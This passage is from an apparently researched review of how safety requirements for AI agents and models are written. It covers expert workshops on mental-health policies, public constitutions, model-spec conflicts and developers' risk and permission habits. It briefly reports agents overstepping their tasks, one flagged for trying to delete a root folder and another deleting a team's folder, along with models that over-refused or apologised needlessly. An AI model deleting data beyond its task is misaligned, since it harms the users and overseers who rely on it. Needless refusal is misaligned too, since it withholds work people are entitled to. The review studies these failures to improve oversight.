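Only five of the 25 benchmarks for agents with a narrow job had verifiable rules for the agent's behaviour across its tasks. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had such rules, although one had rules for individual tasks. A narrow job makes specific rules possible but doesn't guarantee that anyone will write them. If an airline agent can only look up, change and cancel bookings, engineers can go through its few tools one by one and ask what must never happen.

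The coding agent is general-purpose, a group in which Hong and colleagues include agents that can edit files, run commands and use the internet. Such an agent can delete a folder with a delete command, a script it has just written or a tool that synchronises two folders. A program that checks only for the delete command would miss the other two. Blocking every unfamiliar command, as in the table, would close this gap but could make the agent useless for much of its work.

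The company could instead limit what the agent can access. The agent might work on a copy of the project, without access to the email system, and a separate program might transfer its changes after a developer has checked them. Engineers can then enforce the requirement at that one transfer instead of across thousands of possible commands.

A company that trains a general model for others to build on cannot do this, because it doesn't know which tools or data the model will have. An action that is irreversible in one product may be easy to undo in another. Such companies therefore rely partly on behaviour policies, which are written rules that the model has to interpret.

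### Requirements that go out of date

Even a precise requirement can stop matching the system. In *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) use "requirements debt" for the work that builds up when a system changes and nobody updates its requirements. They interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers between March and June 2025 about the systems that cars use to detect and track what is around them, and used thematic analysis on the 16 transcripts.

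After retraining, a system may behave in ways that the documents do not describe, and tests of the previous version no longer cover it. For example, a system that used to detect pedestrians may start predicting where they will walk, although nobody has specified how accurate the predictions must be. New sensors change the data that a model receives, so engineers have to recalibrate the software that combines sensor data. External rules change too. One participant said that crash-safety tests once shared across Europe were now being adjusted for each country. Another reported that new risk-analysis tools give different scores, so teams have to change how they test.

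The interview guide included questions about evolving requirements and their consequences, so it is unsurprising that participants described change as a problem. The researchers also inferred some of the debt. For example, one participant said that the same hardware can behave differently with new software, and the researchers concluded that companies postpone the necessary checks. The study gives a plausible account of how requirements go out of date, but does not show how often this happens or whether it has caused accidents.

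The workshop's results apply to a particular version of the coding agent. If the company gives the agent access to its servers in June, a list of irreversible actions from March will be incomplete. If the company switches to a new model, the 300 clean trials will have been run on an agent it no longer uses. Rismani and colleagues' adaptation of STPA adds retraining, updates and wider use as causes of loss, and they advise updating the analysis when the control diagram changes.

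Saeeda and Abraham recommend keeping a register of overdue checks and reviewing requirements as a routine part of each release. The company could also record which model, tools and assumptions each requirement depends on, so that someone reviews the requirement when any of these change. Some changes will require talking to the developers again. If a faster version makes thousands of edits overnight, Ana may no longer be able to see them all, and her remark from the workshop would be a poor guide to what she would now accept.

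## How have AI companies used workshops to write rules for model behaviour?

A company that trains a general model can put its safety requirements into a behaviour policy. OpenAI calls its policy the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution. Feng and colleagues explain that people who rate or attack a model use such a document as a guide, and that the model can also learn from it during training. Developers write most of these rules themselves. When they have asked outsiders for help, they have used workshops, reviews by clinicians and large online surveys, which give outsiders quite different jobs.

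### Nineteen workshops on mental health

The best-documented case is a series of 19 online workshops that Feng and colleagues observed between January and April 2024. Each lasted 60 to 90 minutes. OpenAI and its data partners recruited and paid the nine mental health experts who took part, all based in the United States. Eight had doctorates in clinical psychology and one had a master's degree. OpenAI's researchers or one of the company's collaborators set each agenda. Feng and colleagues also ran some of the sessions, so they partly shaped the process they described.

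The experts spent most of the earlier weeks sorting the example queries, which required them to agree on labels and decide when to merge two labels. Later they worked mainly on the rules, suggesting changes and merging similar proposals in a shared spreadsheet.

Example conversations helped the experts turn clinical experience into rules. After reading about a user with dark thoughts, one expert wanted the model to ask how severe the thoughts were, how long the person had had them and who could offer support. Another suggested asking users to rate how safe they felt from zero to ten, in case a user could not reach a professional quickly. A third wanted the model to ask what a user could afford before recommending a therapist.

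The experts also spent a lot of time on wording, which several later regretted. The facilitators agreed that a language model could polish much of the text afterwards. This is probably true of style, but small changes in wording can change what a rule requires. For example, "ask about suicidal thoughts" and "ask about suicidal thoughts if the user mentions feeling hopeless" would lead to different conversations.

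The main defect was that the experts had no model that followed their rules. For example, one expert said that therapists sometimes help a client by playing down the client's feelings, but that it would be hard for a model to identify when this helps. The group therefore wrote a rule against models playing down feelings. Nobody checked whether the rule would stop a model from doing this, or whether it would make the model treat every passing worry as serious. One expert warned that a rule that seems good "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize". The experts could have tried their rules on a public chatbot, but the researchers didn't see anyone do this. The researchers suggest that the experts were too busy with the tasks or did not know how to give a chatbot standing instructions.

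Feng and colleagues analysed the workshops separately from OpenAI and focused on how the experts worked. Their study therefore does not show which of the rules, if any, OpenAI used in a released model.

### Trying a rule while writing it

Feng and colleagues responded by building PolicyPad, a tool that lets several people write rules in a shared document. Each person also has a private panel with example conversations and a model that follows the current draft. After changing a rule, they can regenerate the model's reply or continue the conversation. For example, an expert could use a conversation with a suicidal user to test a rule that forbids playing down feelings, and then try the same rule with someone who is annoyed about a late train.

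If a reply is poor, the group can rewrite it together. A second model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then suggests a rule that would lead to a reply closer to the rewrite. It also checks the draft against general guidelines that the group can edit, such as drawing on real professional practice.

To evaluate PolicyPad, the researchers recruited 10 mental health experts and 12 legal experts and divided them into eight groups of two to four. Five of the mental health experts had taken part in the earlier workshops, so some participants had helped to design the tool. Each group spent 25 minutes writing rules with PolicyPad and 25 minutes with a simpler baseline version. One task was about the model's tone and the other was about guardrails, meaning firm limits on what it may do. The researchers varied which tool came first and which task went with it.

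The baseline had the same shared editor and the same model in a side panel, but lacked the interactive examples, the shared rewriting of replies and the check against guidelines. Participants could try their rules on a model in both versions, so the comparison measures only what those features added. It can't show how much the experts in the original workshops lost by not having a model. However, participants using both versions noticed problems in the replies and changed their rules in response.

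### What made a rule novel

Feng and colleagues counted a rule as novel if it added something to the Model Spec, Claude's constitution and a set of principles from earlier workshops with legal experts. They used GPT-4.1 to classify each rule three times, with a different definition of novelty each time. Two members of the research team then made the final decision on the rules classified as novel all three times. Their agreement before discussion was moderate (kappa = 0.41), and they classed a rule as not novel if they could not agree.

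With PolicyPad, 40 of about 77 rules (51.9%) were novel, compared with 10 of about 55 (18.2%) for the baseline. Many of the novel rules described procedures. One mental health group wanted the model to refer users to a human therapist once a conversation called for treatments such as exposure therapy. A legal group wanted it to answer questions about what a user can do, but let a lawyer answer questions about what the user should do.

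Part of the difference may come from the prompts built into PolicyPad. The guideline about professional practice led three of the four mental health groups to discuss motivational interviewing, a standard counselling technique, and some of this went into their rules. The language model o4-mini also suggested rules, which it wrote based on replies the experts had edited. Participants accepted every suggested rule, and one said that the suggestions were useful even when they weren't quite right.

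A rule can be missing from existing policies because it is a bad idea, so a novel rule isn't necessarily a safe one. One legal group wanted the model to withhold help until it had details such as the date and place of an alleged offence. This could prevent advice based on the wrong state's law, but someone who needs to decide tonight whether to speak to the police might give up. Conversely, a rule about crisis helplines could be the most important one in a policy and still not count as novel.

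The experts also rated rules from another group in their field. They typically gave the rules four out of five both for how well they covered important considerations and for how much the experts agreed with them, whichever tool the other group had used. The comparison was too small to rule out a modest difference in quality between rules written with different tools.

PolicyPad gave the experts' rules as written instructions to Meta's Llama 3.3, which the researchers chose because it had little existing policy trained into it. OpenAI trains its models on the Model Spec, so the same rules could work differently in those models, particularly if they conflict with something the model has already learned. Participants saw the replies improve during the session, but they judged the replies themselves, and only in a handful of conversations.

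Feng and colleagues describe the results as rough prototypes that later work would need to turn into policies fit for release. They also note that all but two participants were based in the United States, that each session started with only five example conversations, and that a researcher wrote the users' follow-up messages. Participants rarely challenged others in their group, but different groups reached different conclusions, including on whether a model should ever act like a therapist. A company that invited only one group might not have learned that this question was disputed.

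### Clinicians and ChatGPT's sensitive conversations

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes work with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners to change a released product. The work covered three kinds of conversation: those with signs of psychosis or mania, those about suicide or self-harm, and those that suggest emotional reliance on the chatbot. The clinicians wrote ideal responses, analysed and rated the models' responses, or gave general advice, and some did more than one of these.

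OpenAI wrote guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing sensitive conversations and desirable responses. Outside experts reviewed its definitions and policies, but OpenAI does not describe the clinicians as drafting rules together. It then used the guides to train the model and measure the result. OpenAI released the update on 3 October, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

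OpenAI reports three sets of results, each with its own comparison.

| Kind of conversation | Reduction in undesired responses in actual use, compared with the GPT-5 of August 2025 (OpenAI's estimate) | Reduction in undesired responses in difficult conversations, compared with GPT-4o (clinicians' ratings) | Share of responses that met OpenAI's standard in its automated test, previous and new GPT-5 |
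|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27% and 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% and 97% |

For responses in actual use, OpenAI both defined what counted as undesired and estimated how often it occurred. A 65% reduction leaves about a third of the undesired responses, but OpenAI does not report the original rate, so readers can't work out how many remain. These conversations are rare, but the company estimates that in a given week 0.15% of users, or 1,500 in every million, have one with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

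The clinicians' ratings are a better check because the raters had relevant training, although they belonged to the same network that had helped with the work. They reviewed more than 1,800 responses and agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair agreement. How good this is depends on how often they called a response undesirable. At 75% agreement, kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, would be 0.5 if they did so half the time but about 0.22 if they did so a fifth of the time.

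In the automated tests, the share of responses that failed for severe symptoms fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of almost 90%, whereas the clinicians found a reduction of 39%. The two comparisons involve different older models and possibly different conversations, so they don't contradict each other. The 92% pass rate comes from the automated tests, not from the clinicians.

None of these figures isolates the clinicians' contribution. OpenAI retrained the model, revised the Model Spec, expanded access to crisis hotlines, sent sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take breaks. The 65% figure for self-harm explicitly includes the effect of additional safeguards as well as the improved model. The clinicians' ideal responses may have been essential, or retraining on guides written by OpenAI's own staff might have achieved most of the improvement. Finding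 out would have required a second model trained the same way but without the clinicians' contributions, and OpenAI reports no such comparison. The figures also measure responses, which are only a proxy for what happened to users.

### Anthropic's public constitution

An earlier Anthropic experiment did separate the effect of the rules from the rest of the training. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 American adults for rules for a chatbot. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography, but excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with friends or family. In pilots without this filter, many participants submitted confused statements.

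Participants did not meet in a workshop but used Polis, a website on which people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 examples to start with, and participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement. The organisers then reduced 1,127 statements to 275 by removing duplicates and statements they considered hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible. For example, they removed a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, on the grounds that a constitution cannot give a model the means to do so. A company might still have wanted to consider such reporting as a requirement for the product around the model.

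Polis sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns. To choose statements that both groups supported, the researchers multiplied the estimated probability of agreement in one group by that in the other:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

A statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other scores 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. The researchers chose this cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own.

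The method protects a minority from rules it strongly opposes, but it also leaves out the disputed questions on which a model may most need guidance. For example, the constitution includes neither the statement that put the common good ahead of individual preferences nor the one that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to balance conflicting principles.

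The researchers combined similar statements and reworded them for training. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method, a grader model compares two responses and picks the one that better fits a principle, and these choices become training data. About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own, but the public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

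Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They performed almost identically in tests of language and mathematics. The model with the public constitution relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a test whose questions give too little information for a definite answer. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

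Human raters found no clear difference in helpfulness, but the model with Anthropic's constitution did slightly better on harmlessness. It scored 22 on the Elo scale, which is based on how often raters prefer one model to another, and the public model scored 0. On the usual version of the scale, this means raters would prefer Anthropic's model in about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues describe the difference as only just statistically significant, but Anthropic's own summary of the experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, reports no significant difference in helpfulness or harmlessness.

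The researchers had no direct measure of whether a model followed its constitution. They also used the same training prompts for both models, which Anthropic later called a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may not have applied to any of those prompts. The first versions of both models were so cautious that they could answer "hey" with an apology for earlier harmful responses. Anthropic fixed this by giving less weight to the harmlessness training data, without rewriting any rules. The way a company trains a model can therefore affect its behaviour as much as the rules participants wrote.

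### OpenAI's survey on the Model Spec

In 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge model responses rather than write rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains that each participant reviewed five to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, ranked four possible responses to each prompt, and explained their choice. Participants did not read the Model Spec. This format made the task easier for people without technical knowledge, but because OpenAI had chosen the prompts, participants had little chance to raise a danger the company had not thought of.

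OpenAI then had a version of GPT-5 rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. It agreed with participants about 80% of the time. Most disagreements involved political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. But OpenAI points out that the model had already learned from data about human preferences, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the text of the Model Spec.

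The company tried two ways of turning the differences into proposed rules. In one, a model looked for patterns, suggested changes and tested whether they improved agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals. In one conversation, the researcher recognised that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this preference. This is only one example, but it concerns a serious safety risk.

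OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, reports that the company updated its guidelines on political content. The reviewers also considered risks that participants had not been asked to weigh, such as mass manipulation. OpenAI did not return to the participants to check whether the final proposals matched what they meant. This check takes little effort with nine experts but is harder with 1,000 people.

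The survey measured agreement about responses. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not train one model with the changes and another without them, so the survey provides no evidence of how the new rules affected model behaviour. OpenAI describes this work as continuing, and *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the forms of public feedback the company is investing in.

### Rules that conflict

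People who approve rules one at a time may not notice that two of them conflict. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for such conflicts on a scale no workshop could match. The researchers drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then had language models write requests in which a chatbot could not fully satisfy both values in a pair. In one, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs. Filtering left more than 410,000 requests.

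Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described possible answers ranging from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and the researchers scored the actual answers on this scale. They measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores, using whichever of the two values gave the larger one. They counted 1.5 or more as high disagreement, which means that at least two models' scores were three or more points apart. Most of the models diverged in their answers to more than 70,000 requests.

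The researchers then tested whether disagreement could reveal faults in the Model Spec. Three models from different companies judged, by majority vote, whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with it. If five quite different answers all fail, the rules may allow no acceptable answer. All five answers failed for 1.1% of a random sample of requests, and for 5.1% of requests where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly.

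In some of these cases, two rules conflicted directly. Under the Model Spec, models should assume that users have good intentions, but they should also restrict dangerous information. When a request could serve legitimate research or cause harm, the judges could fault a model whether it answered or refused. Other rules allowed several readings. One answer about whether a company should charge different prices in richer and poorer regions stressed fairness, and another stressed the market. The judges found that both broke the rule to take an objective point of view, although it is unclear what an objective answer would have been.

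A rule can also be too loose to separate good answers from poor ones. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build weapons for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun. The judges passed every response, although only some suggested other ways to stay safe. Similarly, a mental health expert would probably see a difference in quality between a bare refusal and one that includes a helpline number.

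The judges often disagreed. Each pair agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers, and the agreement among all three, corrected for chance, was 0.42. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the resulting outline because everything in it was true, while another rejected it because leaving out established theories made it inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues treat such disagreements as a sign that a rule needs a clearer definition or another example.

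This is useful for finding rules to review, but it doesn't prove that a rule is at fault, because all five models may break a clear rule if their training failed. The researchers' reading of the rules is also sometimes open to dispute. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a breach of the Model Spec, partly because it includes an instruction to help a tobacco company with a business plan. But writing a business plan doesn't require arguing for a false medical claim, and someone who gave more weight to the rules on accuracy could defend the refusal.

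The percentages also come from requests designed to be difficult, so they do not measure how often ordinary users run into a conflict. OpenAI has revised the Model Spec since releasing the version studied and may have fixed some of the problems.

A company could run the same kind of stress test on rules from a workshop before adopting them. In the PolicyPad sessions, one group wanted the model to ask for a user's jurisdiction before giving a full legal answer, while another wanted crisis information to be short and direct. Both rules seem sensible, but they conflict when a user asks how to get a court order against a partner who is threatening them at that moment. A stress test could find this case, but the experts would still have to decide what the model should tell the user first.

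## Which dangers do developers name, and which do they miss?

Companies can only write rules about dangers that someone has thought of. Researchers have used interviews, surveys and diagrams to find out which dangers developers think of, and a few have watched developers work. The dangers developers overlook are harder to study, because nobody has a complete list to compare with theirs. Records of past incidents are a partial substitute, and developers' own lists give some clues about how much is missing.

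### Developers' concerns and recorded incidents

Gao and colleagues asked the 16 downstream developers they interviewed which failures worried them, and sorted the answers into eight groups. Another 86 developers rated how important it was to deal with each group, from 1 to 5. Two researchers then assigned each of 874 incidents, downloaded from the AI Incident Database in January 2025, to one or more of the same groups. In the table, pre-training is a model's original training, and fine-tuning is the further training a downstream developer may do.

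| Concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) | Average importance in the survey | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable behaviour | 8 | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 4.21 | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 4.35 | 27.7% |
| Problems in fine-tuning data | 7 | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Problems in storing and handling data | 4 | 4.35 | 3.1% |
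| Leaks of private data from the model | 8 | 4.55 | 2.1% |
| Problems in pre-training data | 5 | 4.52 | 0.5% |

The concerns developers raised in interviews match the incidents most closely on harmful or biased output, which 13 developers mentioned and which appears in about a third of the incidents. Half of the developers also mentioned unreliable behaviour, the most common kind of incident. A typical case is a self-driving car that runs a red light.

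Developers' concerns and the incidents differ most clearly on irresponsible or unintended use, which includes relying on a system too much. Only six developers raised it and the survey respondents rated it lowest, but it played a part in 31% of the incidents. In one, an automated system dismissed employees without anyone checking its decisions. About 15% of all incidents combined this kind of use with an unreliable system.

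The three concerns that survey respondents rated highest account for few incidents, while the three they rated lowest account for the most. But the average ratings all lie between 4.21 and 4.56, so respondents considered nearly everything very important and hardly distinguished between the concerns.

The incident database can't show which order is right. Its entries come from public submissions and link to news coverage, and a journalist can see a car run a red light but not the private photographs in a training set. If poor data lead a hiring tool to reject women, the database will probably record a biased decision, and the cause may never become public. The low figures for data problems may therefore reflect how hard these problems are for outsiders to see more than how rarely they occur.

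The incidents and the survey also cover different mixes of products. Software that interprets images features in 43% of the incidents but 15% of the projects that survey respondents described, and someone who builds text assistants has little reason to worry about red lights. Incident counts also don't account for how many people were using each system or how badly anyone was hurt.

The way researchers sort concerns can reverse a finding. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, technical failures and limitations made up a larger share of the risks developers named than of recorded harms, but here unreliability is more prominent in the incidents than in the interviews.

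The results suggest that these developers underrate overreliance, but the comparison could not reveal a danger that every interviewee had missed, because the eight groups came from the interviews and there was no group for anything else. When interviewees turned to indirect harms, such as carbon emissions or superintelligence, the interviewer steered them back to technical failures. To look for dangers that no interviewee had thought of, researchers could sort the incidents first, without knowing what the developers had said.

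### Bow-tie diagrams at IBM

A bow-tie diagram has one unwanted event in the middle, its possible causes on the left and its possible consequences on the right, so the lines between them form a bow tie. People add preventive controls between the causes and the event, to keep it from happening, and protective controls between the event and its consequences, to limit the damage if it does happen. Part of the diagram for the coding agent that deleted Ben's folder might look like this.

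| Cause | Preventive control | Event | Protective control | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent takes test results for temporary files | The agent works on a copy of the project | The agent deletes a folder that the team needs | A store keeps deleted files for 30 days | The team loses its test results |
| A developer approves the command without reading it | The approval screen lists the files that will go | | The folder's owner receives a message | Nobody notices for days |

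The diagram shows which causes and consequences have no control, but somebody has to name the event before anyone can draw it. STPA, by contrast, gives analysts a way to search for such events.

For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers for about an hour each. The developers came from different product teams and had all worked on the risks of an AI agent that acts for its users, for example in customer support. In a questionnaire beforehand, they chose the three principles, such as fairness or reliability, that concerned them most in their product, and rated how relevant various related risks were. In the interview, each developer ranked five risks picked at random from those they had rated relevant, then drew a bow-tie diagram for one risk that their team had already tried to reduce. The diagrams therefore show how developers deal with a danger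 they know about, and the ranking shows their priorities.

Nineteen developers worried about inaccurate results, which get worse when an agent builds on its own mistakes. Sixteen mentioned actions that nobody can explain or trace, 14 mentioned leaks of confidential or personal information, and ten mentioned attacks on or damage to the tools and data an agent can reach. A cybersecurity team had flagged one participant's agent for "trying to find and delete root folder", the folder that contains everything else on a computer.

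Lee and colleagues compared the concerns raised in the interviews with the AI Risk Atlas, an existing catalogue, and identified ten risks. The catalogue did not fully cover three of them: agents that break the rules developers give them, errors that build up across the parts of a system, and delays that build up in the same way. A team working only from the catalogue could have missed these.

In the ranking exercise, 14 developers gave priority to risks that would make the agent worse at its task, 13 to risks that would deter users, and 12 to serious failures after release. Eleven considered legal consequences, and nine considered what clients or the business wanted at the time. One developer postponed dealing with the risk that an agent might exploit its users' trust, because it was "much longer along the road map". A risk could also rank higher because it was hard to address. For example,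 one developer ranked leaks of company data highly because nobody fully understood how to prevent them.

The developers also described dangers they could not deal with properly. Thirteen said mature controls for agents did not exist yet, and ten had no good way to assess the risks in their product. Seventeen worried that the available controls were inconsistent, since many use one language model to check another, which one developer called "introducing another point of failure".

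Many of the controls restricted the agent. Fifteen developers replaced some of its choices with fixed actions or response formats, and seven had people confirm or revise what it did. One developer tried to make every action reversible, but they and another participant found that this was not always possible.

To look for blind spots, Lee and colleagues compared the developers' concerns with an earlier survey of about 10,000 people in ten countries. Privacy and the availability of jobs were among the public's main worries about AI, but the developers put little emphasis on either. Fourteen developers mentioned leaks, but they were thinking mostly about company and customer data, and less about how much an agent has to know about a person to act for them.

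Lee and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the developers were unaware of these harms. The questionnaire and the interview both asked about their own product, and someone who builds a customer support agent may know that it could replace staff without considering that a product risk. The participants also came from one company and had already worked on risks, so they were probably more aware of risks than most developers.

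### Strict limits and hurried approvals

Coding agents regularly ask developers for permission, and the answers show which dangers developers take seriously while they work. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 went on to the questions about permissions. In the survey, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrative control of a computer. Fewer ruled out deletion altogether (23%), but 69% were less likely to permit it than other actions.

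Their habits were less strict, with only 48% saying they read permission requests carefully, while 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee who did check each request said that it "really is exhausting", and another said there were too many to go through. But most respondents (77%) paid more attention when a request involved changing or deleting something or granting greater privileges.

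Nearly all respondents (98%) were more willing to grant permission if the agent would only read. This makes sense if the main concern is damage to files, but an agent that reads a file of passwords can expose them without changing anything.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) compares what developers want from coding agents with what they do in practice. It uses a larger survey of 203 developers who use these agents, conducted in August and September 2026. In the survey, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 63% said they required approval or a warning before risky actions. But 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without looking at it closely. The share who did so ranged, by kind of action, from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using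 the internet or connected tools.

Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were only slightly less likely than the others to often approve at least one kind of action without close review (61% compared with 67%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers may have learned to inspect code because they can return to it later, whereas a permission request interrupts them and requires them to predict what will happen.

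Developers who knew about past incidents were not more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. People who use agents more may hear about more incidents and also approve more requests, but the difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. This doesn't show that hearing about an incident makes developers careless, but it suggests that a safety briefing may not change what they approve.

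Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers willing to give an agent more freedom. Reliability came up in 66% of the answers, but only 19% mentioned limiting or undoing mistakes, the idea behind the example theme about irreversible actions. Other developers may care about this but not have thought of it when they answered.

Both studies rely on self-reports, and developers may understate how often they click "yes". A quick approval can also be reasonable for a familiar command. Wu and colleagues did not ask about lists of actions that developers had approved in advance. They also removed 380 of 583 submissions, mostly because people had finished too quickly.

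An experiment that Salerno and colleagues cite comes closer to measuring what people do. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped its task. Participants blocked fewer of these actions when they wrote general rules beforehand than when they decided on each action separately. In most of their rules, they chose to have the agent ask them, which postponed the decision.

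For *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers about security and then watched them complete coding tasks with an AI assistant. None of the engineers they watched included a security requirement in the first prompt, even if they had just described the relevant weakness in the interview. Some had ways of catching problems later, such as asking the assistant whether any security concerns remained. The tasks were short and the sample was small, but the gap between what the engineers knew and what they asked for is striking.

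A workshop would probably have recorded these engineers as aware of the danger. But a requirement that depends on them remembering to ask for secure code would not have worked, at least not from the first prompt. Organisers therefore need to ask both what the agent should never do and what people did the last time a request appeared. In the coding-agent workshop, Chloe's admission that she no longer reads the prompts is at least as useful as a list of forbidden commands.

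### The chance of hearing about a danger

Suppose that a share p of all developers would mention a particular danger if they took part in a workshop. The chance that a given participant doesn't mention it is 1 − p, so the chance that at least one of n participants does is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows the result for a workshop with 12 developers and how many developers it would take to have a 95% chance of hearing about the danger.

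| Share who would mention the danger | Chance that at least one of 12 mentions it | Developers needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 29 |
| 5% | 46% | 59 |
| 1% | 11% | 299 |

The last figure is calculated in the same way as the 300 trials of the coding agent. A few dozen participants are enough to find a fairly common concern, but finding one that only 1% would mention requires 299 developers, and no company will invite that many.

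The formula assumes that participants mention the danger independently of one another, which colleagues rarely do. If the 12 developers come from three teams and everyone in a team knows the same things, they count as little more than three people. The chance of hearing a concern that 10% would mention then falls from 72% to about 27%. But discussion can also bring out more concerns, since one person's story may remind another of a similar failure.

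Organisers can raise p by choosing participants and questions well. If only the people who handle crash reports know that the agent sometimes deletes files, inviting one of them will help more than doubling the size of the workshop. But if nobody knows about a hazard, p is zero, and a workshop of any size will miss it.

### When interviews stop producing anything new

Gao and colleagues report reaching saturation, with nothing new coming up, after 13 interviews. Salerno and colleagues found few new codes after their twelfth interview and none in the last two of 18.

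Guest, Bunce and Johnson's *How many interviews are enough?* (2006), which Gao and colleagues cite, is a common justification for such numbers. It used 60 interviews with women in Ghana and Nigeria and reached saturation within the first 12. Hennink and Kaiser's *Sample sizes for saturation in qualitative research* (2022) reviewed similar tests and found that studies usually reached saturation after 9 to 17 interviews, particularly if the participants were similar and the question was narrow.

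These numbers may be adequate for describing how a group sees its situation, because common views come up early and a few rare ones hardly change the description. Rare remarks matter more in a search for hazards, because one of them may be the one about the deleted folder. Two interviews without anything new are also weak evidence that no concerns remain to be found. A concern that 10% of developers would mention has an 81% chance of not coming up in two interviews and a 59% chance of not coming up in five.

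The result also depends on what the researchers count. Gao and colleagues had 29 codes for developers' concerns but measured saturation by the broader groups they sorted those codes into. If the last interviewee had been the first to describe an agent deleting a folder, the case would have fit under "unreliable behaviour" and the number of groups would have stayed the same.

Braun and Clarke object that analysts create themes by interpretation. This objection applies less to hazards, because whether a command can destroy the only copy of a folder doesn't depend on how anyone reads a transcript. But even if participants have nothing more to say, that reflects only who took part and what they were asked. The product may still have hazards that none of them has encountered.

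### Estimating what two teams missed

A company could try using capture-recapture to estimate how many hazards its developers have missed. Biologists use this method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them and release them, then count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software engineers have used it to estimate how many faults remain in a program after several people have inspected it.

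Suppose two teams study the coding agent independently. One finds 30 hazards and the other finds 24, with 12 in common. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 30 hazards, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all hazards, its list of 24 is 40% of the total, so the estimated total is:

30 × 24 / 12 = 60

The two lists contain 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different hazards, which leaves about 18 that neither team found. This estimate is rough because the numbers are small. A standard correction for small samples gives a total of 59, with a 95% interval from about 42 to 75, so the teams may have found all of the hazards or only slightly more than half.

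Somebody also has to decide which hazards count as the same. One team might write "the agent deletes files" and the other "the agent deletes a folder that has no copy". If the company treats three more such pairs as matches, the overlap rises to 15 and the estimated total falls to 48.

The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. In practice, some hazards are much easier to find than others. Suppose the agent has another 40 hazards that neither team can see, because both have only tried it on their own projects. The true total is then 100, but the two lists don't change and the estimate is still 60. Obvious hazards also make the estimate too low, because both teams find them and the overlap grows. With 18 hazards in common, the estimate would be only 40.

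The estimate is likely to be too low if the teams have similar training and use the same checklist, and it can be too high if they search in different places. For example, if one team reads the code while the other interviews customers, they might have only six hazards in common, which would give an estimate of 120. A small overlap between similar teams therefore suggests that many hazards remain to be found, but a large overlap is weak evidence that few remain.

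The studies of developers described above did not have separate teams list the hazards of the same product. The workshops by Govers and colleagues come closer, since six teams listed risks of the Salieri chatbot and four listed risks of the kidney system. One could compare those lists, but the teams used different methods, and all the teams for each product worked from the same description. If it left something out, every team would probably have missed it.

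### What happens when several teams analyse one system

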